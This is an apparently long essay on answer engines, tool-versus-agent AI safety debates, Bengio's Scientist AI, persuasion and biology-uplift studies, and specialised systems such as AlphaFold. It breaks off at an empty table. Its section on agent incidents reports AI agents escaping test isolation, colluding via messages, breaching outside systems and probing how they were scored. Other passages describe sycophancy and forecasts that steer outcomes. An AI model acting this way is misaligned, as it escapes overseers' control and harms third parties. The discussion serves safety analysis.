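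This view gives a good reason to show sources. If an answer is a digest of what other people wrote, readers need to know who those people were. But the view is less convincing as an account of everything large models can do. Farrell and colleagues claimed that these models differ fundamentally from intelligent agents and that making them larger won't change this. Yet large models have written proofs of 2025 Olympiad problems that were not in any library, and developers now use the same kind of model to run agents that carry out long series of actions. *AI as Social Technology*, an essay that builds on their article, still calls it a category error to treat large models as self-motivated agents in the making, but a program without motives of its own can do far more than point readers to existing work.

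### Whether the sources support the answers

In 2023 Nelson Liu, Tianyi Zhang and Percy Liang of Stanford checked whether the citations given by four early answer engines, including Bing Chat and Perplexity, supported the sentences they were attached to. On average, the citations fully supported only 51.5 per cent of the sentences, and about a quarter of the citations did not support their sentence. The answers that people rated as more useful also tended to have less accurate citations, so readers could not rely on their impression of an answer's quality.

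The largest test since then was *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), which the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, produced with the BBC and other members. Journalists from 22 organisations in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, assessed how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about current affairs. The study covered about 3,000 answers, according to Pew Research Center, which also reported the first figure below. The other figures come from the EBU.

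| Problem | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Any problem | 81% |
| At least one significant problem | 45% |
| Serious sourcing problem, such as a missing or misleading attribution | 31% |
| Major inaccuracy, such as an invented detail or outdated information | 20% |

Gemini had significant problems in 76 per cent of its answers, largely because of poor sourcing. Assuming each assistant supplied a quarter of the answers, the other three averaged about 35 per cent. All four used the same basic format, so a gap this large suggests that many of Gemini's faults came from how Google built it.

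The journalists were well qualified to spot errors about the news, but their employers also compete with these assistants for readers. The published findings include no comparison with people who searched for the answers themselves, so they can't show whether a list of links would have left readers better informed.

The assistants were also improving. The BBC had run a similar test earlier, and the EBU and BBC reported that the share of answers with significant problems, as judged by the BBC alone, had fallen from 51 per cent in that test to 37 per cent in the later one. Companies have since replaced the models tested, so the exact figures are a poor guide to current assistants. The German broadcaster DW reported in *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, its page on the project, that the EBU was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis.

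### Who opens the links

Even a perfect citation helps readers only if they follow it. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links ...* (2025) draws on the browsing records of 900 American adults, who made 68,879 different Google searches in March 2025. Pew repeated these searches in April, and 18 per cent produced an AI summary.

| What people did next | Pages with an AI summary | Pages without one |
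|---|---|---|
| Clicked an ordinary search result | 8% of visits | 15% of visits |
| Clicked a source cited in the summary | 1% of visits | Not applicable |
| Ended their browsing session | 26% of visits | 16% of visits |

At that rate, people open a cited source about once for every hundred summaries they see. Nearly all the summaries listed several sources, so a lack of links can't explain the low rate. Even when there was no summary, people clicked on an ordinary result in only 15 per cent of visits, so showing sources didn't guarantee that anyone would read them.

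Google's summaries appeared for 8 per cent of searches of one or two words and 53 per cent of searches of ten words or more, and people who type long questions may behave differently with or without a summary. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages That Produce an AI Overview* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026), Pew researchers adjusted for the length and form of each query and for each person's habits. The main estimate was −0.68 on a logarithmic scale, meaning the odds of a click were roughly half as high when a summary appeared (e^−0.68 ≈ 0.51), before smaller adjustments for the type of query. The researchers made no claim about cause, because nobody had controlled who saw a summary.

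In *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) ran an experiment that could show cause and effect. They recruited 1,065 Americans who used Google in Chrome on a desktop computer, and had them use a browser extension for two weeks in January and February 2026. The extension left the results pages of 396 people unchanged. For another 374, it removed any AI Overview and moved the other results up to fill the gap. More than 95 per cent in both groups either noticed no change or were unsure.

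The table shows the average number of clicks to outside websites per search, leaving out advertisements.

| Type of search | Overviews shown | Overviews hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Google produced an overview | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| – overview at the top of the page | 0.32 | 0.60 |
| – overview lower down | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Google produced no overview | 0.63 | 0.66 |

Overviews reduced clicks to other websites by about 38 per cent when they appeared, and raised the share of searches without any such click from 54 to 72 per cent. The last row serves as a check because the extension changed nothing on those pages, and the small difference between the groups there could easily be chance. Google produced overviews for about 42 per cent of searches, so the loss across all searches was roughly 0.42 × 0.23 ≈ 0.10 clicks per search, or ten for every hundred searches.

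For the remaining 295 participants, the extension redirected every search to AI Mode. Many removed it or installed another extension to get around the redirect. Those who stayed clicked on far fewer outside websites, but they were probably the people who liked AI Mode most, so Agarwal and Sen treated this part of the study as exploratory. The number who left still suggests that many people don't want a conversation in place of every search.

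### When a missing click is good news

Someone who wants to know the height of Mount Fuji can read it on the results page and leave satisfied. Search companies call this "good abandonment". *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments* (2026) describes a measure meant to predict when this has happened and, across twelve experiments, compares it with how often people came back to search. In one experiment with a new ranking model, clicks improved but predicted good abandonment fell. In another, an older measure based on clicks got worse while predicted good abandonment improved. These are a program's predictions, not users' own reports, but they show why a fall in clicks alone can't prove that a search system has become less useful.

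In the AI Overviews experiment, however, people who no longer saw overviews rated the ease of finding information and the quality of their results just as highly as people who still saw them. This is evidence against the claim that overviews make searching much more convenient. But the survey, taken after two weeks, could easily have missed a few seconds saved on each search, and it didn't test whether people had ended up with correct answers.

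The loss to publishers is clearer. In a later summary with slightly revised figures, Agarwal and Sen reported that links inside overviews produced only about 8 per cent of all clicks. People who clicked through stayed no longer than those in the other group and were no less likely to leave immediately, although Google had claimed that overviews send websites higher-quality visits.

Farrell and colleagues had described this conflict in general terms, as one in which writers and distributors need each other but each profits by getting the other's contribution cheaply. If nobody pays for reporting any more, answer engines will have no new reporting to summarise. The UK's competition authority has proposed letting publishers keep their pages out of AI Overviews. Agarwal and Sen doubted that this would restore much traffic, because an overview discourages clicks even to publishers that opt out.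 Their two-week experiment couldn't show whether publishers will produce less.

### Speed and depth of learning

In a randomised experiment at Microsoft Research in 2023, people researched cars using either a traditional search engine or a search tool based on a language model. Those who used the language model tool finished faster, typed fewer queries and enjoyed it more. Their decisions were about as accurate as the other group's when the tool was right, but they often accepted its mistakes when it was wrong. In a second experiment, the researchers coloured the parts of an answer that were likely to be unreliable, and people caught many more errors.

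These results support both sides. Composed answers saved time, as Metzler's team had hoped, but some people trusted them too much, as Shah and Bender had feared. Better models make fewer mistakes, but people may become less alert to those that remain. The coloured warnings are encouraging because they helped people without taking the answer away.

In 2025 Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun published seven experiments, with more than 10,000 participants in total, that tested learning about a topic rather than finding a fact. People learned about a practical topic, such as how to plant a vegetable garden, from either a language model's summary or ordinary web links. They then wrote advice for someone else. Those who had used summaries put less effort into their advice, which was shorter and less original. Readers who didn't know how the advice had been produced were less likely to adopt it.

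This pattern appeared even when both groups received the same core facts, so errors in the summaries can't explain it. Melumad and Yun proposed that people learn more deeply when they have to find and combine information themselves. The experiments measured the advice people wrote soon afterwards, not what they remembered months later or could do in a garden. They also tested people who read a summary, not people who asked a chatbot to set exercises or question their reasoning. Still, these experiments are the best evidence for Shah and Bender's claim that search has value beyond delivering the answer.

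### Faults of the model and faults of the page

In 2021 someone asked Google for the ugliest language in India, and it answered Kannada, which about 40 million people speak. Google had taken this from a web page that expressed one person's prejudice. Shah and Bender argued that a system should challenge a question like this, since answering it implies that the question makes sense. A more capable model can challenge the question, and may handle it better than a list of links that starts with the offensive page.

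In 2025, Desheng Hu and colleagues examined Google's results for questions about baby care and pregnancy. According to the summary by Chapekis and colleagues, AI Overviews appeared for 84 per cent of the questions and gave inconsistent information. Suitable medical warnings appeared in only 11 per cent of the overviews and 7 per cent of Google's featured snippets, which quote a web page directly instead of composing an answer. Since the snippets did no better, the language model can't be the main cause of the missing warnings. Both formats give a short answer without the surrounding advice, but Google could require a warning in either.

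A tenant facing eviction may get an answer from a chatbot that is entirely accurate and correctly cited, yet still not learn which other organisations exist or how they differ. The chatbot can list them if asked, but someone new to the subject may not know to ask. A search engine also ranks some pages above others, but it leaves the alternatives in view.

Google could keep the answer and make the sources more prominent. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, overviews reduced clicks only when they were at the top of the page. Moving them below the first few results might therefore preserve much of the traffic to other websites. But Google chose where each overview went, and it may have put them lower for searches in which people would have clicked anyway. Agarwal and Sen pointed out that an experiment would have to vary the position at random to settle this.

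## Is a system that only answers safer than one that acts?

Someone who gets a wrong answer from a search system has a chance to notice the mistake before acting on it, whereas software that acts on its own conclusions may do damage before anyone notices. This is the simplest reason to think that a machine that only answers is safer than one that acts. The argument works well for Google Maps, but people disagree about whether it would still work for a machine more capable than its users.

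### Karnofsky's tool

Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, raised the question in his 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute, now called MIRI. He complained that its researchers assumed an AGI would be an agent. The discussion thread *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* (2012) reprints this part of the critique.

Karnofsky described a tool and an agent as two short programs that both start by calculating which action would score highest on some measure, given the available data. The tool then shows the user this action, its likely results and other high-scoring options, while the agent carries the action out. He thought programmers could separate this calculation from the step that follows in most modern software, and so choose which second step to use.

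Karnofsky also distinguished his tool from an oracle. Writers on AI safety usually imagined an oracle as an agent that its builders had locked in a box, or as one with a carefully designed goal of answering helpfully, so people would depend on the box or the goal to keep them safe. Karnofsky's tool needs neither because it has no goals. It may misinterpret a question and rank the wrong option first, but it has no motive to deceive anyone.

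Some people had objected that a tool would need to gather data, which is already a kind of action. Karnofsky replied that the tool could treat its existing data as fixed, use a few simple and safe ways of collecting more, and otherwise report to the user what data it lacked. Others expected an AGI to become an agent by improving its own code. Karnofsky thought a tool could take part in self-improvement for a set number of rounds and produce another tool.

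### Yudkowsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Singularity Institute, answered a month later. Yudkowsky (2012), in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, argued that "show me the plan" is a simple instruction only in English. A Google Maps for every kind of problem would need four parts that nobody knew how to build:

- a way to understand what the user wants;
- a model of the world that predicts the results of actions;
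- a way to find good plans without checking every possible one;
- a way to explain the chosen plan.

An agent also needs the first three, so Yudkowsky expected the two programs to be much more alike inside than outside, and he expected that making either one safe would require the same specialists.

He used Rubik's Cube to show how much the third part involves. Researchers took about thirty years to prove that some positions need at least 20 moves and then write a program that solves any position in 20 or fewer. Unlike a program that compares routes to the airport, a planner that outdid people at such problems would have to do original research and write its own programs.

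Explaining a plan can be just as hard. If someone asks the chess computer Deep Blue why they should move a pawn, the full answer is a tree of billions of continuations. If a planner proposes a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, people may be unable to check for themselves that the protein will fold as predicted.

Builders could require the system to give explanations that people understand, but Yudkowsky thought this would cause other problems. In an example he borrowed from a commenter, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program replies that the patient will certainly die soon. The patient despairs and commits suicide, which gets rid of the disease at no cost and makes the prediction true.

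This can happen only if the program chooses its words by predicting how the patient will react. It can't happen if the program follows Karnofsky's order, choosing a treatment first and reporting it afterwards. Yudkowsky replied that a program can't explain something well without predicting what the listener will come to believe. If its builders then score it on those beliefs, or on how happy the listener is, it may earn a high score by manipulating the listener. He didn't claim that any particular failure was certain.

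Fourteen years later, Yudkowsky's first obstacle looks smaller. Language models usually interpret requests correctly, although nobody has formally defined what users want. People can also test some answers they can't follow, for instance by making the protein in a laboratory. His point about explanations has held up better, since people still can't rely on a chatbot's account of its own reasoning.

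Karnofsky's argument also has a gap, because a language model doesn't list possible actions, score them and display the scores. Whether it has any reason to mislead the reader depends on what its training rewarded.

### Bostrom's comparison

The philosopher Nick Bostrom compared oracles and tools in his book *Superintelligence* (2014) and saw several advantages in an oracle. Its builders can confine it more easily than a machine that needs to act, and can even limit it to answering yes or no. They can also put the same question to several oracles and compare the answers. Even an oracle that nobody trusts is useful for problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. For example, finding the two prime factors of 8,051 takes some work, but anyone can check the answer by multiplying 83 by 97. But an oracle would give great power to whoever controlled it, and would offer little protection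 if that person used it foolishly or maliciously.

Bostrom was more doubtful about tools. He described an experiment in which a program searched for a circuit that would produce a regular signal. The winning design passed the test by working as a radio and picking up signals from nearby computers instead of generating its own. Bostrom feared that a far more powerful search might satisfy its instructions in an equally unexpected but dangerous way, or might itself involve planning. He suggested that building an agent on purpose might be better than letting one emerge by accident.

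The radio circuit shows that a program without goals can still produce something its users never intended, so the absence of goals is not enough to make a tool safe. But the researchers discovered what it was doing by examining the circuit before anyone relied on it. This supports Karnofsky's preference for showing results first, at least when people can examine them.

### A forecast that changes the outcome

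An answer can also affect the world simply because people believe it. Suppose a respected forecaster publishes the chance that a bank will fail. If the forecast is below 30 per cent, customers stay calm and the chance of failure is 2 per cent. If it is 30 per cent or higher, they rush to withdraw their money and the chance is 90 per cent.

| Published forecast | Chance of failure after publication | Accurate? |
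|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | Yes |
| 20% | 2% | No |
| 50% | 90% | No |
| 90% | 90% | Yes |

Forecasts of 2 and 90 per cent are both accurate, so the forecaster has to choose between them for some other reason. That choice largely determines whether the bank survives.

A program trained to score well might choose between the two forecasts for a bad reason. A common way to score forecasts is to square the difference between the forecast and the result, where failure counts as 1 and survival as 0. The average penalty is 0.02 × 0.98² + 0.98 × 0.02² ≈ 0.02 for the 2 per cent forecast and 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09 for the 90 per cent forecast, so this score happens to favour the forecast that saves the bank. But if a panic made failure 99 per cent likely, a 99 per cent forecast would have an average penalty of only about 0.01. A program that learned from the results of its published forecasts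 could then learn to cause the panic, because a nearly certain collapse is easier to predict than a less certain survival.

### Scoring the answers nobody reads

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on AI safety, proposed a way to remove this incentive, which he called a counterfactual oracle. It works as follows:

1. The oracle writes its answer, and a random device decides whether to hide it.
2. If the device hides the answer, nobody reads it. People wait to see what happens and score the oracle on how well it predicted the result.
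3. If the device releases the answer, people may use it, but the oracle gets no score.

The oracle can score well only when its answer influences no one, so it gains nothing by manipulating its readers. In effect, it predicts what would happen if it gave no answer.

This can make its answer less useful. Suppose rumours have already raised the bank's chance of failure to 40 per cent without any forecast. The oracle's best answer is 40 per cent, but publishing it would start the panic and raise the chance to 90 per cent, even though the oracle would have no incentive to cause this.

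The method also wastes some answers. If the device hides one answer in a hundred, 10,000 questions produce only 100 scores, and each hidden answer may be a warning that someone needed. Armstrong's method suits only questions whose results people can measure without reading the answer. It can't easily score a plan, because people have to read a plan to carry it out.

### Bengio's predictor without a stake

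Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, now leads the non-profit LawZero, which is trying to design a machine close to Karnofsky's tool, called "Scientist AI". *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the central part of the design, a predictor that is "disinterested" in the sense that it has no stake in what its predictions cause.

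Bengio and colleagues blamed two features of current training for goals that no designer intended. A model that learns to imitate human writing may also learn to imitate human drives, such as self-preservation. Developers then often train it further on people's ratings, which rewards answers for their effect on the person reading them. The group wanted a predictor that can forecast how goal-seeking agents behave without becoming an agent itself.

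#### Recording who claimed what

Each record in the Scientist AI's training data would carry one of two labels, "factual observation" or "communication act". Factual observations are direct measurements, outputs of computations and proven statements. Nearly everything else is a communication act, which records that a particular source said something at a particular time. For example, the claim that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards would appear only as something the Flat Earth Society's website said in 2025.

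The predictor would then estimate whether each claim is true. It starts from a prior, *P*₀, which is a set of initial probabilities that favours simpler explanations of the world. It aims for the posterior, *P*ₙ, which is what those probabilities become after taking account of a dataset *D*ₙ of *n* records. For a statement *y* in a context *x*:

*P*ₙ(*y* | *x*) = *P*₀(*y* | *x*, *D*ₙ)

Suppose a claim has a prior probability of 10 per cent, and a website then publishes it. If the website would publish the claim 80 per cent of the time when it is true and 40 per cent of the time when it is false, the probability that the claim is true rises to 0.1 × 0.8 / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.4) ≈ 18 per cent. A model that learned only to imitate the website would repeat the claim.

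A second component, the "Explainer", suggests unstated facts that might account for a record. Whenever a source makes a claim, the Explainer has to include the possibility that the claim is true. A user could therefore ask whether something is true and get a different answer from the one people usually give.

#### No reward for the effects of answers

Bengio and colleagues set a rule that no part of training may reward, penalise or select a predictor because of what its answers cause, or might cause, after people use them. Developers can't even choose between two versions by measuring which made fewer errors after release. They may, however, record later events as ordinary data for a future round of training.

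The team illustrated a mathematical version of this rule with a marker that moves one step left or right along a line. If a predictor forecasts a chance between 25 and 75 per cent that the marker will move right, that becomes the actual chance. A predictor could steer the marker to position 10 by forecasting 75 per cent when it is left of 10 and 25 per cent when it is right of 10. But the rule treats left and right as mirror images, so an ideal predictor that forecasts 75 per cent at position −3 must forecast 25 per cent at position 3. It therefore can't pull the marker towards 10 from every position. As the team acknowledges, it could still pull the marker towards zero, because that pull is the same on both sides.

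Bank forecasts remain a problem, because a forecast of 2 per cent and one of 90 per cent would each be accurate once published. The Scientist AI leaves the choice between them to separate software around the predictor, and that software must follow explicit rules that people can audit. One rule might be to publish the forecast that causes less harm. The whole system would then steer the outcome, but people could see where the choice was made and change the rule.

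The surrounding software would also include a guardrail that uses the predictor to estimate how much releasing an answer would raise the chance of a specified harm. It measures this in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If the chance of harm is 1 per cent when the answer is withheld and 3 per cent when it is released, the log-odds rise by ln(0.03/0.97) − ln(0.01/0.99) ≈ 1.12. With a threshold of 1, the guardrail would withhold the answer.

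#### The safety bound

A guardrail is only as good as the predictor that supplies its estimates. Bengio and colleagues therefore tried to limit the chance that training produces a "dangerous" predictor, meaning one that would raise the risk of the specified harm above an acceptable level even behind the guardrail. They proved that, under their assumptions,

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

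They sorted all possible predictors into bands by how well each fit the training target. *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training. *C* is the largest factor by which training could multiply this share. If one predictor in a billion were dangerous and training could make dangerous ones at most a thousand times more common, the chance would be no more than one in a million.

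The argument that *R* is tiny depends on serious harm requiring many coordinated mistakes. In the paper's example, the predictor is a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that gradually harms 100 users, with 100 critical moments for each, so the guardrail has to miss the danger 10,000 times. If 1 per cent of predictors made each mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share that made all of them would be 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

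This figure, which the paper offers only as an illustration, depends almost entirely on the assumption of independence. If one predictor in a thousand instead underestimated any harm that builds up slowly, that single flaw could cause all 10,000 mistakes, and the share of dangerous predictors would be about one in a thousand. The design requires training to cover questions about harm, which should correct some flaws of this kind. The paper's theorem doesn't assume independence, but nobody can directly calculate *R* or *C* in practice. Researchers could disprove a claim that *R* is small by finding many dangerous predictors, but failing to find any wouldn't prove the claim.

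The case for a limited *C* is that nothing in training points towards the dangerous predictors, so training should favour them only by accident. This is plausible, but given a limited *C*, the proof takes only a few lines of algebra, so most of the argument for safety is in the assumptions. These include that nobody has designed the prior or the data to cause harm, and that an ideal predictor would be safe behind the guardrail. The second assumption may not hold, because the acceptable risks from many individual answers could add up to an unacceptable one.

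#### What the argument leaves out

The bound covers only dangers that arise from the predictor's own hidden goals or similar patterns of error. Bengio and colleagues explicitly excluded several others:

- honest mistakes that result from too little data or computing power;
- people who use accurate predictions to do harm;
- agents that other developers build on top of the predictor;
- deliberately deceptive questions, and groups of predictors that interact.

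The exclusion of agents matters most when comparing the predictor with machines that act. A program that repeatedly queries the predictor for the action that would best achieve a goal, and then takes that action, is an agent even if the predictor has no goals. Yudkowsky's point that tools and agents are similar internally applies here, because an accurate predictor is most of what such an agent requires.

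The Scientist AI is also still largely a plan. The paper lists requirements for the program that would label the data but doesn't provide a finished algorithm. The predictor is not supposed to start from an existing language model, so developers couldn't simply convert the models they already have.

### Flattery from a machine that only answers

Existing chatbots provide some evidence for Bengio's diagnosis. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) found that people sometimes preferred a well-written answer that agreed with them to a correct one. Models trained on such preferences can learn to flatter users without being asked to.

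In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become too flattering. The company later explained that adding users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. A chatbot can do harm through flattery without running any other software, for example by telling someone that their dangerous plan is a good one.

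This is also a modest real example of what Yudkowsky warned could happen when a machine is scored on how its listeners feel. It undermines the assumption that a system has no reason to mislead people if it only displays its conclusions, though it doesn't show that Bengio's training would remove the problem.

Users also catch fewer mistakes than Karnofsky's argument requires. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) reviews earlier research and concludes that people often accept incorrect AI recommendations, and that adding explanations doesn't reliably help. If a tool is almost always right, its users may stop checking and miss a rare serious mistake.

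### How persuasive text can be

A machine that only writes text could still have a large effect if it were unusually good at changing people's minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on AI's ability to persuade, with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations.

In the first experiment, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a human or an AI persuader, and rated it again. Most conversations lasted around 14 minutes. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid research time and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

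For the second experiment, 43 of the debaters returned for coaching. They could practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. The table shows how far each group moved people's opinions, compared with a chat unrelated to politics.

| Human persuaders | Average shift | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
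| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

Among people who had opposed a proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to humans, depending on the group of persuaders. In another experiment, the AI could only talk to people, yet it was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting them to donate real money to Save the Children.

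Hackenburg and colleagues attributed much of the AI's advantage to speed and volume. Debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Limiting how much an answering system can write might therefore reduce its influence, though the restricted AI was still as persuasive as some of the world's best debaters.

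In these experiments, the researchers told the AI to persuade people. The results therefore show what a text-only system can do for someone who wants to change opinions, but not how often a chatbot would try to change them without being told to. The participants had also agreed to have a conversation, whereas someone using a search tool can ignore what it writes.

### Advice that people have to carry out

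People who worry about misuse often give the example of a chatbot that helps an amateur make a biological weapon. The chatbot can't do the laboratory work itself, so the danger depends on how much its advice helps an inexperienced person do it. Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, studied this in the largest public randomised trial of its kind. Novices attempted a series of laboratory tasks with help from either language models or the internet alone.

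Of the participants with language models, 5.2 per cent completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6 per cent of those with the internet alone. Language models had done better than experts on some written tests of biology, but this advantage did not carry over to novices doing laboratory work. Relying on a person to do the physical work evidently removed much of the benefit, as supporters of answer-only systems would expect.

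So few people in either group finished that the trial can't rule out a moderate benefit or a moderate disadvantage. It also used models from mid-2025, and newer ones may give better instructions or diagnose a novice's mistakes more accurately. The result applies least to tasks that need no practical skill. Someone who wants to break into a computer can often copy and run what a model writes, and an agent can do this without them.

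### Agents that went beyond their tests

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its agents' ability to carry out cyberattacks when some of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published an independent investigation in August 2026. It found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 had joined the attack. METR judged that they had mainly been trying to understand how the test scored them.

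In late July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three real organisations during tests its staff had set up incorrectly, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026). In September, an OpenAI agent got around restrictions on its internet access during training and contacted an outside chatbot, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026).

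These are the clearest cases in which the difference between informing and acting mattered. If the same models had only been able to describe an attack, a person would have had to decide to carry it out, and the companies' staff didn't want to attack Hugging Face. The cases show that a model can go well beyond the targets its developers had in mind, but they don't show how often agents cause harm in ordinary use, since the first two involved tests that asked the models to hack something.

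The incidents also weaken the case for a powerful oracle in a box. The companies meant to confine these agents to their tests, but the barriers failed. Builders of an oracle would depend on similar barriers, although a system that can only return text to one person is much easier to isolate than one that needs a network and other software to work.

The apparent interest in the scoring system fits Bengio's concern about rewarding results. An agent that gets a high score by completing a task may also get one by interfering with how people measure success. A predictor that is never rewarded for the effects of its answers should have less reason to do this, but it would also not have been trained to complete the tasks companies want agents for.

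Kasneci and Kasneci recommended a compromise in which the model proposes actions and separate software decides whether to allow them. Low-risk actions could go ahead automatically, medium-risk ones would need a person's approval, and high-risk ones would need an independent check. This compromise applies Karnofsky's distinction to each action instead of the whole system.

Human review would be hard to apply at the scale of the Hugging Face incident. If a reviewer spent 30 seconds on each of the 70,000 messages and files, the task would take more than 580 hours, or over 14 weeks of full-time work. Developers would therefore need another program, such as Bengio's guardrail, to do most of the checking, and people would have to trust it to select which actions to show them.

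## Have specialised or general systems been more useful?

Companies accept some risk from general-purpose agents because they expect a lot of useful work in return. But specialised systems can be useful too. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which only predicts the shapes of proteins, brought its builders a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

### From a sequence to a shape

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Hill and Stein (2026) reported in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* that finding one shape by experiment can take months or years and cost $100,000 or more. Reading a protein's amino acid sequence is cheap, so biologists know far more sequences than shapes.

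Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021), in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, described how the program gets from one to the other. In simplified form:

1. It lines up the protein's sequence with similar sequences from other organisms.
2. It uses patterns in how these sequences vary. If a change at one position usually comes with a change at another, the two positions probably touch in the folded protein.
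3. It estimates how every pair of positions is related and revises the estimates until they fit together. If A is 4 ångströms from B, and B is 5 from C, then A and C can be at most 9 apart. (An ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimetre.)
4. It places the amino acids in space, then runs the result through the network again several times to refine it.

The output is a position for every atom except hydrogen, with an estimate of how reliable each part of the prediction is.

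DeepMind trained AlphaFold on protein structures from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of experimental results. The team then had it predict about 350,000 more structures, kept the most confident predictions, and trained a new network on both sets. AlphaFold improved considerably, although Banko and Brill's word-choice program had got worse when it learned from too many of its own labels. Perhaps AlphaFold improved because the team gave the new network less complete inputs, which made the old predictions harder to copy.

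The main test was CASP, a competition held every two years. Entrants receive protein sequences and have three weeks to predict the proteins' shapes, which experimenters have found but not yet released, according to *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2*. In 2020 AlphaFold's median backbone error was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom (about 1.4), while the next best entry's was 2.8. On 3,144 protein chains released after AlphaFold's training data ended, its median error was 1.46 ångströms, so most of the accuracy carried over to ordinary research.

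### What biologists did with it

DeepMind has released predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins, and *AlphaFold* (Hassabis, Jumper and colleagues, 2025) reports over three million users. Those figures show that biologists wanted the predictions, but they don't measure what biologists achieved with them.

Innovation Growth Lab (2025) found that researchers who built on AlphaFold 2 submitted 45 to 49 per cent more experimental structures. DeepMind supported the study, though the Lab kept control of the analysis. Hill and Stein, however, found that the total number of new experimental structures hardly changed. Both results can be true if the most productive laboratories adopted AlphaFold first, and Hill and Stein cite a study that found that they did.

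Hill and Stein's study used a natural experiment. Biologists learned little from a protein's predicted shape if they already had an experimental one, but a lot if they had none. After the predictions were released in 2021, basic research on proteins without experimental shapes grew by 16 to 25 per cent relative to the others. By 2024 the difference was more than 35 per cent, according to NBER's *AI Tools and Scientific Innovation* (2026). Hill and Stein found no similar increase in early drug research, although companies don't publish all of their results.

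Experimenters also used AlphaFold's predictions as starting points for working out structures from their own data. Berkeley Lab reported that a team led by Tom Terwilliger compared the predictions with experimental evidence and concluded that they were best treated as very useful hypotheses. AlphaFold has therefore sped up one step of biological research, but the other steps still take time.

### Forecasts learned from past weather

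Weather forecasting is the other strong case for specialised systems. Traditional forecasts use the laws of physics to calculate how the atmosphere will change, which takes a supercomputer. In 2023 Google DeepMind published GraphCast, a network that learned from 39 years of weather data. It takes the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago, predicts the state six hours ahead, and uses its predictions as input for the next step until it has a ten-day forecast.

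The weather model GraphCast beat the main forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts on about 90 per cent of 1,380 measures, and it produced a forecast in less than a minute on one chip. In February 2025 the centre began running its own learned model every day, alongside its physics-based model.

The learned models still depend on physical models, which forecasters use to turn scattered observations into the complete picture of the atmosphere they start from. Learned models can also do badly in conditions unlike those they were trained on. In 2025 Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues found that the European centre's physical model was still better than learned models at forecasting record-breaking heat, cold and wind.

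In both protein structure prediction and weather forecasting, the task stays the same from year to year, there are decades of examples, and anyone can measure how far a prediction was from the truth. Watson for Oncology, by contrast, had no agreed answers to learn from, and XCON's builders had to keep rewriting its rules because the products changed.

AlphaFold's training examples were expensive to produce, though. The Protein Data Bank holds about 130,000 unique structures, which would cost $13 billion at $100,000 each. DeepMind got them free because governments and universities had already paid for them. DeepMind also borrowed AlphaFold's basic design, the Transformer, which is the same kind of network as ChatGPT (Fortune, 2025). AlphaFold's specialisation lies in its training data and the geometry its designers built into the network.

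### Two routes to an Olympiad medal

Researchers have tried both specialised and general systems in mathematics, and the International Mathematical Olympiad is a shared test for comparing them. It has six problems worth seven points each.

DeepMind's entry in the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad combined AlphaProof, which writes proofs in the formal language Lean, with AlphaGeometry 2, which handles only geometry. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta et al., 2025) reports a combined score of 28 out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. For each of the three problems it solved, AlphaProof generated many variants, such as simpler or more general versions, and practised on them for two to three days. It solved neither of the two problems in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arranging things.

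A year later, general language models did better under stricter conditions. In *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, Luong and Lockhart (2025) reported that Gemini read the problems in ordinary language and wrote its proofs within the contestants' time limit. OpenAI announced the same score for an experimental model. The software developer Simon Willison noted that neither model used other software or the internet.

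| Year | System | Score | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
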